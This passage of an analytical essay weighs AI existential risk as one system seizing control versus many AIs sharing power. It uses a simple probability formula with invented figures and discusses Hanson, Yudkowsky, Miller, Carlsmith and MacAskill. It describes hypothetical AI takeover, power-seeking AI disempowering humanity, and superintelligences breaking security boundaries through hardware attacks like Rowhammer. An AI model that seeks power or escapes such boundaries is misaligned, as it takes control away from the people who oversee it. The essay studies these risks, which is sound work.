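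Yudkowsky called this unfair. He said that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson answered by describing a human stepping on an ant. The human may not be trying very hard, but to the ant it looks like total war, and the human could suffer badly if he reveals his intention and has greatly underestimated the ant. Similarly, he argued, if new AIs cannot take over easily, projects that announce a plan to take over could needlessly provoke a serious conflict.

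Hanson made this point for the case where Yudkowsky is wrong about takeoff, but it has some force even if Yudkowsky is right. A project announces its plans before its AI exists, which gives the neighbours time to attack or to start their own project. Hendrycks and colleagues later based their theory of deterrence on the expectation that countries would react this way. A promise to serve everyone's considered wishes would calm the neighbours only if they believed the project was both honest and competent.

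### A ruler that only forbids

A singleton might do less harm if it did nothing except prevent catastrophes. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) gives a reason to think something like this may become necessary. He argues that nearly every technology that is more powerful for good is also more powerful for harm, just as a knife that cuts broccoli well also cuts flesh well. If technology keeps getting more powerful in this way, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily.

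*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's case for mass surveillance, gives a reply that also applies to Huemer's argument. Even if a deadly engineered pandemic were possible, surveillance would be worthwhile only if the government used it to stop the pandemic and did no greater harm with it afterwards. The paper says neither is very likely under any familiar form of government, and that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also work.

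For AI, the narrowest version of such control would be an authority that enforces one ban. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty that sets up an international body to monitor AI development, stop large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledges it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Such limits may not last. Caplan gives the example of a world environmental agency, which would end up running much of its members' domestic policy if it had enough power to achieve its goals. An authority over AI would probably face similar pressure to expand, since it would have to inspect chips, power supplies and research everywhere. If it has a 0.5% chance each year of using these powers to take over, the risk is about 10% over twenty years and 63% over two hundred. This cumulative risk is a good reason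 to give the authority an end date, although it might refuse to disband.

According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that forbids anyone to build superintelligence. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who has worked for decades on secure cooperation between programs that do not trust each other, thinks such a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, and he considers a singleton the greatest danger. He would rather spread power out and preserve human institutions while AI develops. The two look for the source of their disagreement in *Foresight Institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour conversation from 2025.

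A pause in AI development could make a single winner more likely. Law-abiding developers might stop while a secret project carried on, and it could end up much further ahead than anyone is today. The authority enforcing the ban might also be tempted to build the forbidden AI itself. But a pause that actually stops the leaders gives others time to catch up, which makes a single winner less likely. The effect therefore depends largely on how well the ban works.

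Even if Miller is right that a pause makes a singleton more likely, how much that matters depends on how much more dangerous a singleton is than a shared world. Suppose a pause raises the chance of a singleton by 20 percentage points. If 90% of singletons are catastrophes but only 20% of shared worlds are, this adds 14 points to the total risk, and the pause has to make AI a good deal safer in other ways to be worth it. If 90% of shared worlds are catastrophes too, it adds nothing. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences that don't care about people to be fatal whether there is one or many, so for him a higher chance of a singleton is a minor drawback compared with the time a pause would gain.

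The conversation covers whether many superintelligences would leave humans out of their coalitions. It also covers computer security, because Miller's approach needs boundaries that a much smarter system can't break. The speakers discuss seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code does what its designers specified, and Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. A proof about software holds only if the hardware behaves as expected, and Rowhammer makes the hardware misbehave. Secure boundaries would also have to withstand attacks based on facts about hardware that a superintelligence knew and people did not.

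### One mistake or many conflicts

In their chapter on nanotechnology for the volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder identified war and dictatorship as the two greatest near-term threats and warned that trying to prevent one may lead to the other. If defence is relatively easy, many powers could coexist even if some were unreliable. Otherwise, each additional armed power adds another chance of madness, accident or escalation, so they concluded that there should be as few such powers as possible.

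Suppose each power has a 20% chance of ending up with terrible goals, and each pair of powers has a 0.5% chance of fighting a war that destroys everything. A single power would have no rival to fight, but it would have a 20% chance of ruining the whole future. Adding powers raises the risk of war because it adds pairs that could fight. Three powers make three pairs, and ten make forty-five.

| Number of powers | Chance of a fatal war | Chance of losing everything, if each power's goals go wrong independently | Chance of losing everything, if all go wrong together |
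| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 36% |

If the errors are independent, three powers are much safer than one, and ten are about as dangerous as one, though for a different reason. The best number depends entirely on the invented rates. Spreading power leaves the average share of the future that falls to terrible goals at a fifth, but makes it much less likely that such goals get either all of the future or none of it.

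The last column is the more worrying one for AI. The leading models share a basic design, and developers train them in similar ways on much the same text. If such training tends to produce unintended goals, ten companies could all make the same mistake. Having more developers would then protect people only if some of them built their AIs differently or found the flaw in time to warn the rest.

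## How does the disagreement change estimates of existential risk?

Anyone with views on who will control the future, and on how well each kind of future would go, can combine them into one estimate of existential risk. Let p be the chance that one system gains control, a the chance of existential catastrophe if it does, and b the chance of existential catastrophe if none does. Then

risk = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

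A pessimist might expect one system to win and humanity to lose either way. Suppose she puts p at 90%, a at 90% and b at 95% (figures invented to show how the formula behaves). Her estimate of the risk is then 81% + 9.5%, or 90.5%.

Suppose she then reads Hanson and decides that no project will pull far ahead, so she lowers p to 10%. Her estimate rises to 94.5%, because she now expects a future with many AIs, which she thought slightly worse. Suppose instead she keeps her view of takeoff but decides that many AIs would leave humans a decent share, so she lowers b to 10%. Her estimate falls only to 82%, because she still doubts there will be many AIs. If she changes her mind about both, it falls to 18%.

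| | b = 95% | b = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **p = 90%** | 90.5% | 82% |
| **p = 10%** | 94.5% | 18% |

Either change alone leaves her expecting catastrophe. The effect of changing p is proportional to the difference between a and b, which is only five points in her estimates. The effect of changing b is proportional to 1 − p, the chance of a shared future, which she puts at 10%. Separately, the first change adds 4 points to her risk estimate and the second removes 8.5, for a net reduction of 4.5. Making both changes together removes 72.5 points, because the product of the two changes (0.8 × 0.85) removes another 68.

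For an optimist who starts at 18%, the risk rises to 82% if he is wrong about p alone and to 94.5% if he is wrong about b alone. As long as a stays at 90%, he has to be right about both questions, whereas the pessimist has to be right about only one.

The pessimist could also become hopeful without conceding anything to Hanson. If careful work lowered a from 90% to 10%, her risk estimate would fall to 18.5%, with p and b unchanged. Yudkowsky's early programme of working out an AI's goals in advance rested on roughly this hope.

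### Planning for worlds that can survive

The pessimist's 90.5% estimate of existential risk leaves a 9.5% chance of survival. Nine points of that come from worlds where one system wins and turns out well, and half a point comes from shared worlds. So about 95% of her chance of survival lies in worlds where one system wins. That doesn't by itself mean she should plan only for those worlds, even though she expects nearly all shared worlds to be lost.

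That doesn't follow, because the 95% describes where survivors would probably find themselves if nobody did anything more, and the value of extra effort depends on how far it changes the odds. Work that lowers a by x reduces total risk by p × x, and work that lowers b by y reduces it by (1 − p) × y. Neither expression includes her current chances of survival in each kind of world.

Suppose a year of work on a single AI's goals would lower a from 90% to 89.9%, while a year of work on treaties would lower b from 95% to 93%. The work on goals would reduce total risk by 0.09 percentage points and the work on treaties by 0.2. The treaty work would be more than twice as useful, even though it helps only in worlds that made up about a twentieth of her total chance of a good outcome. With p at 90%, work on shared worlds is the better choice whenever it lowers b by more than nine times as much as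 the other work lowers a.

There is still a case for putting most of the effort into the likelier branch, because completely solving the problems of a single system would remove up to 81 points of risk, while completely solving those of shared worlds would remove at most 9.5. But the first few people to work on a neglected problem often achieve more than the next few. If the benefit in each branch grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, and the branches are otherwise alike, the best division of a hundred researchers puts ninety on the likelier branch and ten on the other.

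Another danger is that people may assume whichever outcome suits their field. A mathematician may prefer to assume that one system will win, because that leaves one well-defined problem to solve, while an economist may prefer to assume a shared world, where contracts and institutions matter. Such assumptions also tend to accumulate. If a plan depends on three lucky circumstances, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, the chance that all three occur is 0.8%.

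The plan may also do harm in the futures its author ignored. Suppose p is 50%, a is 90% and b is 30%, and a well-meaning project decides to race for control. Its good intentions lower a to 80% if it wins, but the fear it causes among its rivals raises b to 45% if nobody wins. The project's founders, who assumed there would be a winner, see only the ten-point drop in a, while total risk rises from 60% to 62.5%. Hanson warned of this kind of harm from announcing an AI that will take over the world.

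Someone who is unsure about p has a reason to favour work that helps in both branches. A reliable way to give AIs the goals their developers intend might lower both a and b. If it lowered each by one point, total risk would fall by one point whatever p is.

So far, survival has counted the same in both branches, but it may be worth more in one of them. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that people who calculate the value of reducing one danger often ignore the others. Saving people from a plague does less for the distant future if something else will probably kill their descendants soon. Thorstad's example is a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion on biosecurity cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version of the model, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of human life saved. When Thorstad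 recalculated it assuming a 20% risk of human extinction every century from all sources together, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000.

If the risk per century is a constant r, humanity can expect to complete (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 4 at 20%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Suppose a shared world that survives takeoff still faces a 1% risk each century, while a good singleton would cut this to 0.1%. Saving the singleton world then secures about ten times as much future, and the pessimist should prefer work on shared worlds only if it changes the odds about ninety times as much. This conclusion depends on a singleton being that much safer for a very long time, and on giving people in the distant future the same weight as people today.

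### What do published estimates measure?

Most public discussion is about total risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that spread online in September 2026, when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists several such figures, including 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Neither figure comes with a value for p, a or b.

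Without those values, people who appear to agree may want opposite things. Here are three imaginary people who all put the risk at 50%.

| | p | a | b | Risk | Risk if p rises by 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fears a single ruler | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 58% |
| Fears a world of many powers | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 42% |
| Fears both equally | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

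The first would give up a lot to prevent a singleton, the second would give up as much to create one, and the third wouldn't care.

The most detailed published estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
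| --- | --- |
| People can affordably build AIs that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
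| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises in the report. Earlier arrival of powerful AI can't explain the whole increase, because the product would be only 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. He must also have raised his probability for at least one of the other premises, or his allowance for catastrophes that don't fit all six. He had originally put that allowance at a percentage point or two.

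Carlsmith chose not to divide his estimate by whether one AI or many take power, because he thinks what matters is whether humans have been left out. He notes that chimpanzees have no power over their future, even though no single human rules the world. He considers the human position precarious if nearly all the most capable AIs seek power in unintended ways and run most of science and the economy, even if no single AI dominates.

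The distinction would matter most for the fifth premise. His 40% could apply to every kind of takeoff, or it could be an average of, say, 60% when one project is far ahead and 20% when none is. On the first reading, the overall risk is 5% in both kinds of world. On the second, it is nearly 8% when one project is far ahead and under 3% when none is. His comments suggest some difference, since he says that a loss of a trillion dollars is especially unlikely to grow into total disempowerment if takeoff is slow. But he also points out that slow progress and shared progress are not the same thing.

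His 5% also covers only part of the formula. It leaves out people who use obedient AIs to seize power, which belongs in a, and forms of misalignment that don't involve seeking power. He calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, and says that plausible changes to the premises give results between about 1% and 40%. He also warns that long chains of premises can bias an estimate downwards, since people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. A list of conditions for survival can instead bias the estimate of risk upwards. If survival needs six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did, the chance of survival is about 26%.

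Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a formula that looks closer to the one above:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that AI then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ the chance that an AI that starts with good goals fails to correct them when circumstances change. If all four are 50%, the result is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

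This formula separates cases where AI takes over from cases where it doesn't, and sets the risk from AI to zero in the latter, but it doesn't distinguish takeover by one AI from takeover by many. Growiec and Prettner's "takeover" includes firms handing decisions to AIs because competitors do the same, which could easily happen in a world of many powers. They expect one AI to prevail eventually, because software can copy itself onto all available hardware, and they add that a lasting balance among several AIs would also be bad for humans. So they give reasons to think p and b are high, but don't estimate either. They also say that, to their knowledge, no one has asked experts to estimate even their four probabilities.

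Surveys give even less detail. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports researchers' answers to three versions of a question about existential risk, with medians of 5% or 10%. One version was about AI advances in general, one about humans failing to control AI, and one about the next hundred years. None covered how many AIs would be involved. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find plausible. In his own survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried.

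An older survey comes slightly closer. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Müller and Bostrom report answers they collected in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would go from human level to far beyond it within two years, and the mean estimate for existential catastrophe was 18%. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask how likely catastrophe would be after a fast or slow takeoff. If the 10% were a value for p, b would have to lie between 9% and 20%, whatever a was, because shared worlds would have 90% of the probability. But a fast takeoff can have several winners, and a slow one can end with a single ruler, so these figures are weak evidence about b.

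None of these estimates gives separate figures for a future decided by one system and a future decided by many. Caplan's guesses about lasting totalitarianism come closest, since they vary with the number of countries left. But they cover only one kind of catastrophe, and he wasn't thinking mainly of AI.

### What counts as losing?

Two people can also expect the same futures and still give very different values for b. Suppose that if no system gains control, six outcomes are possible, with the following invented chances.

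| What happens in a shared world | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| A war destroys all intelligent life | 5% |
| Humans die out, and AIs with empty lives carry on | 5% |
| Humans live on without power among AIs with empty lives | 10% |
| Humans live on without power among AIs with rich and happy lives | 10% |
| Humans keep a say, but competition wastes most resources | 30% |
| Humans keep a say, and most resources go to good uses | 40% |

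If only the end of all intelligent life counts as a loss, b is 5%. If human extinction counts, b is 10%. If permanent disempowerment counts as well, b is 30%. If a loss means that most of the possible value is gone, b is 50%, because the fourth row no longer counts and the fifth does. With p at 10% and a at 90%, total risk rises from 13.5% under the narrowest definition to 54% under the last. In practice, a would also change with the definition, since a human dictator would probably keep some people alive.

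Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covered anything that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An AI civilisation that replaced humanity would not meet the first condition, because intelligent life would still exist, but it could meet the second. Counting only sudden disasters would miss what he called a "whimper", the kind of loss most characteristic of a shared world. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but then gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value.

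The survey of AI authors asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so its figure combines the first four rows. Growiec and Prettner do much the same. Carlsmith separates disempowerment from catastrophe with his sixth premise, to which he gives 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance that the future goes well even if humans lose power. He says this could happen if, for example, the AIs are conscious and happy or share some of our values. He adds that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them.

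Even "potential" is hard to define. A permanent dictatorship could produce a wonderful future if the dictator decided to, so in one sense its potential is intact. Defining an existential catastrophe as a large fall in the expected value of the future would avoid this problem, but then, as Carlsmith notes, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as one.

### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

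The formula classifies every future as either survival or catastrophe. This loses little information if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", relies on something like this assumption. It says that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

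In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and a co-author argue against the rule. The rule rests on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which holds that possible futures fall into two tight clusters of value, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can move a future outside both. If this is true, all that matters is which cluster we end up in.

In their example of what can go wrong, terrorists have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity with engineered diseases this century, and a singleton in the form of a strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. The government would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5% for as long as civilisation lasts. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 100, then doing without it has an expected value of 99, and setting it up has an expected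 value of 95. Maxipok still favours the government, as would anyone who used only the risk formula, because a 5% loss is too small to count as a catastrophe.

MacAskill and his co-author consider three reasons for believing in Dichotomy. The first is that any civilisation that becomes good enough may go on improving until it is nearly ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. They accept that very rich people may have little left to buy for themselves, and might spend their remaining money on what they believe is right. But such people could be mistaken and spend it on endless temples.

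The second reason is that value may have an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people might already be close to the best possible world, since few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. In that case, almost any decent future would be close to the limit. The reply is that badness seems to have no matching lower limit. A hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad, so bad futures could vary hugely in value instead of clustering near zero.

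The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a civilisation that doesn't aim for it achieves practically nothing. The evidence is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. MacAskill and his co-author remain undecided on this point.

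Their main objection to Dichotomy applies directly to shared worlds. If different groups own different parts of space, some may use their resources well and others badly, so the total value can fall anywhere between the extremes. They also argue that we should be uncertain how the value of possible futures is distributed, and that averaging a view with two clusters of outcomes with other views gives more weight to intermediate outcomes. They admit this second argument is too quick, because if the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy is true, that case could dominate the average. But they think weighing theories this way leads to absurd results, because theories on which ever larger amounts of value are possible would override everything else.

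Dividing resources among many groups could bring back something like two clusters of outcomes. Suppose a thousand equal groups each have an independent 50% chance of using their share well. Nearly all such futures would achieve between 47% and 53% of the possible value, so the main alternatives would be extinction and a future with about half the possible value. With only two groups, there would be a 25% chance of achieving everything, a 25% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of half. MacAskill and his co-author can answer that the value around which surviving futures cluster can change. If better-motivated people settled slightly more of space, each share might have a 51% chance of being used well, and the future would be better without any change in the chance of catastrophe.

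A defender of Maxipok can also say that it is only a rule of thumb, so a counterexample doesn't refute it. The fair test is whether people do better by following it than by following another rule. Rival governments may find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should shape it. A weaker form of Dichotomy might also be enough to support the rule in most cases. Perhaps most outcomes that could become locked in would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential value, and so count as existential catastrophes.

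If intermediate futures are common, though, b depends heavily on how much value must be lost to count as a catastrophe. Suppose every shared future achieves exactly 40% of the possible value. If a catastrophe means losing more than half of the value, b is 100%. If it means losing more than two-thirds, b is zero. Suppose also that a singleton has an even chance of achieving everything or nothing, so that a is 50% by either definition. The shared future looks twice as dangerous as the singleton by the first definition and perfectly safe by the second, but under both its expected value is 40% of what is possible, compared with 50% for the singleton. The average value of each kind of future is then more informative for comparing them than a and b.

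### When p, a and b depend on one another

The formula is always mathematically true if a is the chance of catastrophe *given* that one system gains control, and b is the chance given that none does. People are likely to make mistakes when they estimate the three numbers separately.

Suppose there are two equally likely accounts of how AI develops. If progress is abrupt, p is 90%, a is 90% and b is 50%. If it is gradual, p is 10%, a is 30% and b is 20%. The risk is 86% in the first case and 21% in the second, for an average of 53.5%. Averaging each number first gives p = 50%, a = 60% and b = 35%, and a risk of 47.5%. This is too low because a single winner is evidence that progress was abrupt, and a single winner is more dangerous when progress is abrupt. The correct value of a is therefore 84%. Carlsmith warns of a similar difficulty with his own premises, because it is hard to imagine fully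 what one would believe after learning that the earlier ones were true.

For the same reason, the example of the pessimist who changed only p was somewhat unrealistic. If she became convinced that AI progress is smooth, she would probably also expect more time to find and fix mistakes, which would lower a and b.

A singleton created by treaty also belongs under p, but it has little in common with an AI that has defeated everyone, so one value of a can't describe both. It is better to give each kind of singleton its own line.

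| Who ends up in control (invented figures) | Chance | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI with goals nobody intended | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| A small group using AI | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| A body created by treaty | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Nobody | 60% | 40% | 24% |

The total is 41%. Suppose diplomacy raises the chance of the treaty body to 40% and lowers the chance of "nobody" to 40%. The total falls to 36%. Someone using the simple formula would first set a at 42.5%, the average for the three kinds of ruler. If they then raised p from 40% to 60% without changing a, they would get 41.5% and conclude that the treaty had slightly increased the risk.

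Finally, all three numbers need a date. A world with no single ruler at the end of takeoff may get one a thousand years later, and b has to include the chance that this ruler is catastrophic. Suppose 30% of shared worlds are lost while power is still divided, half of the rest later come under one ruler, and 40% of those rulers are catastrophic. Then b is 30% + 0.7 × 0.5 × 40%, or 44%, rather than the 30% we would get by counting only the period of divided power.
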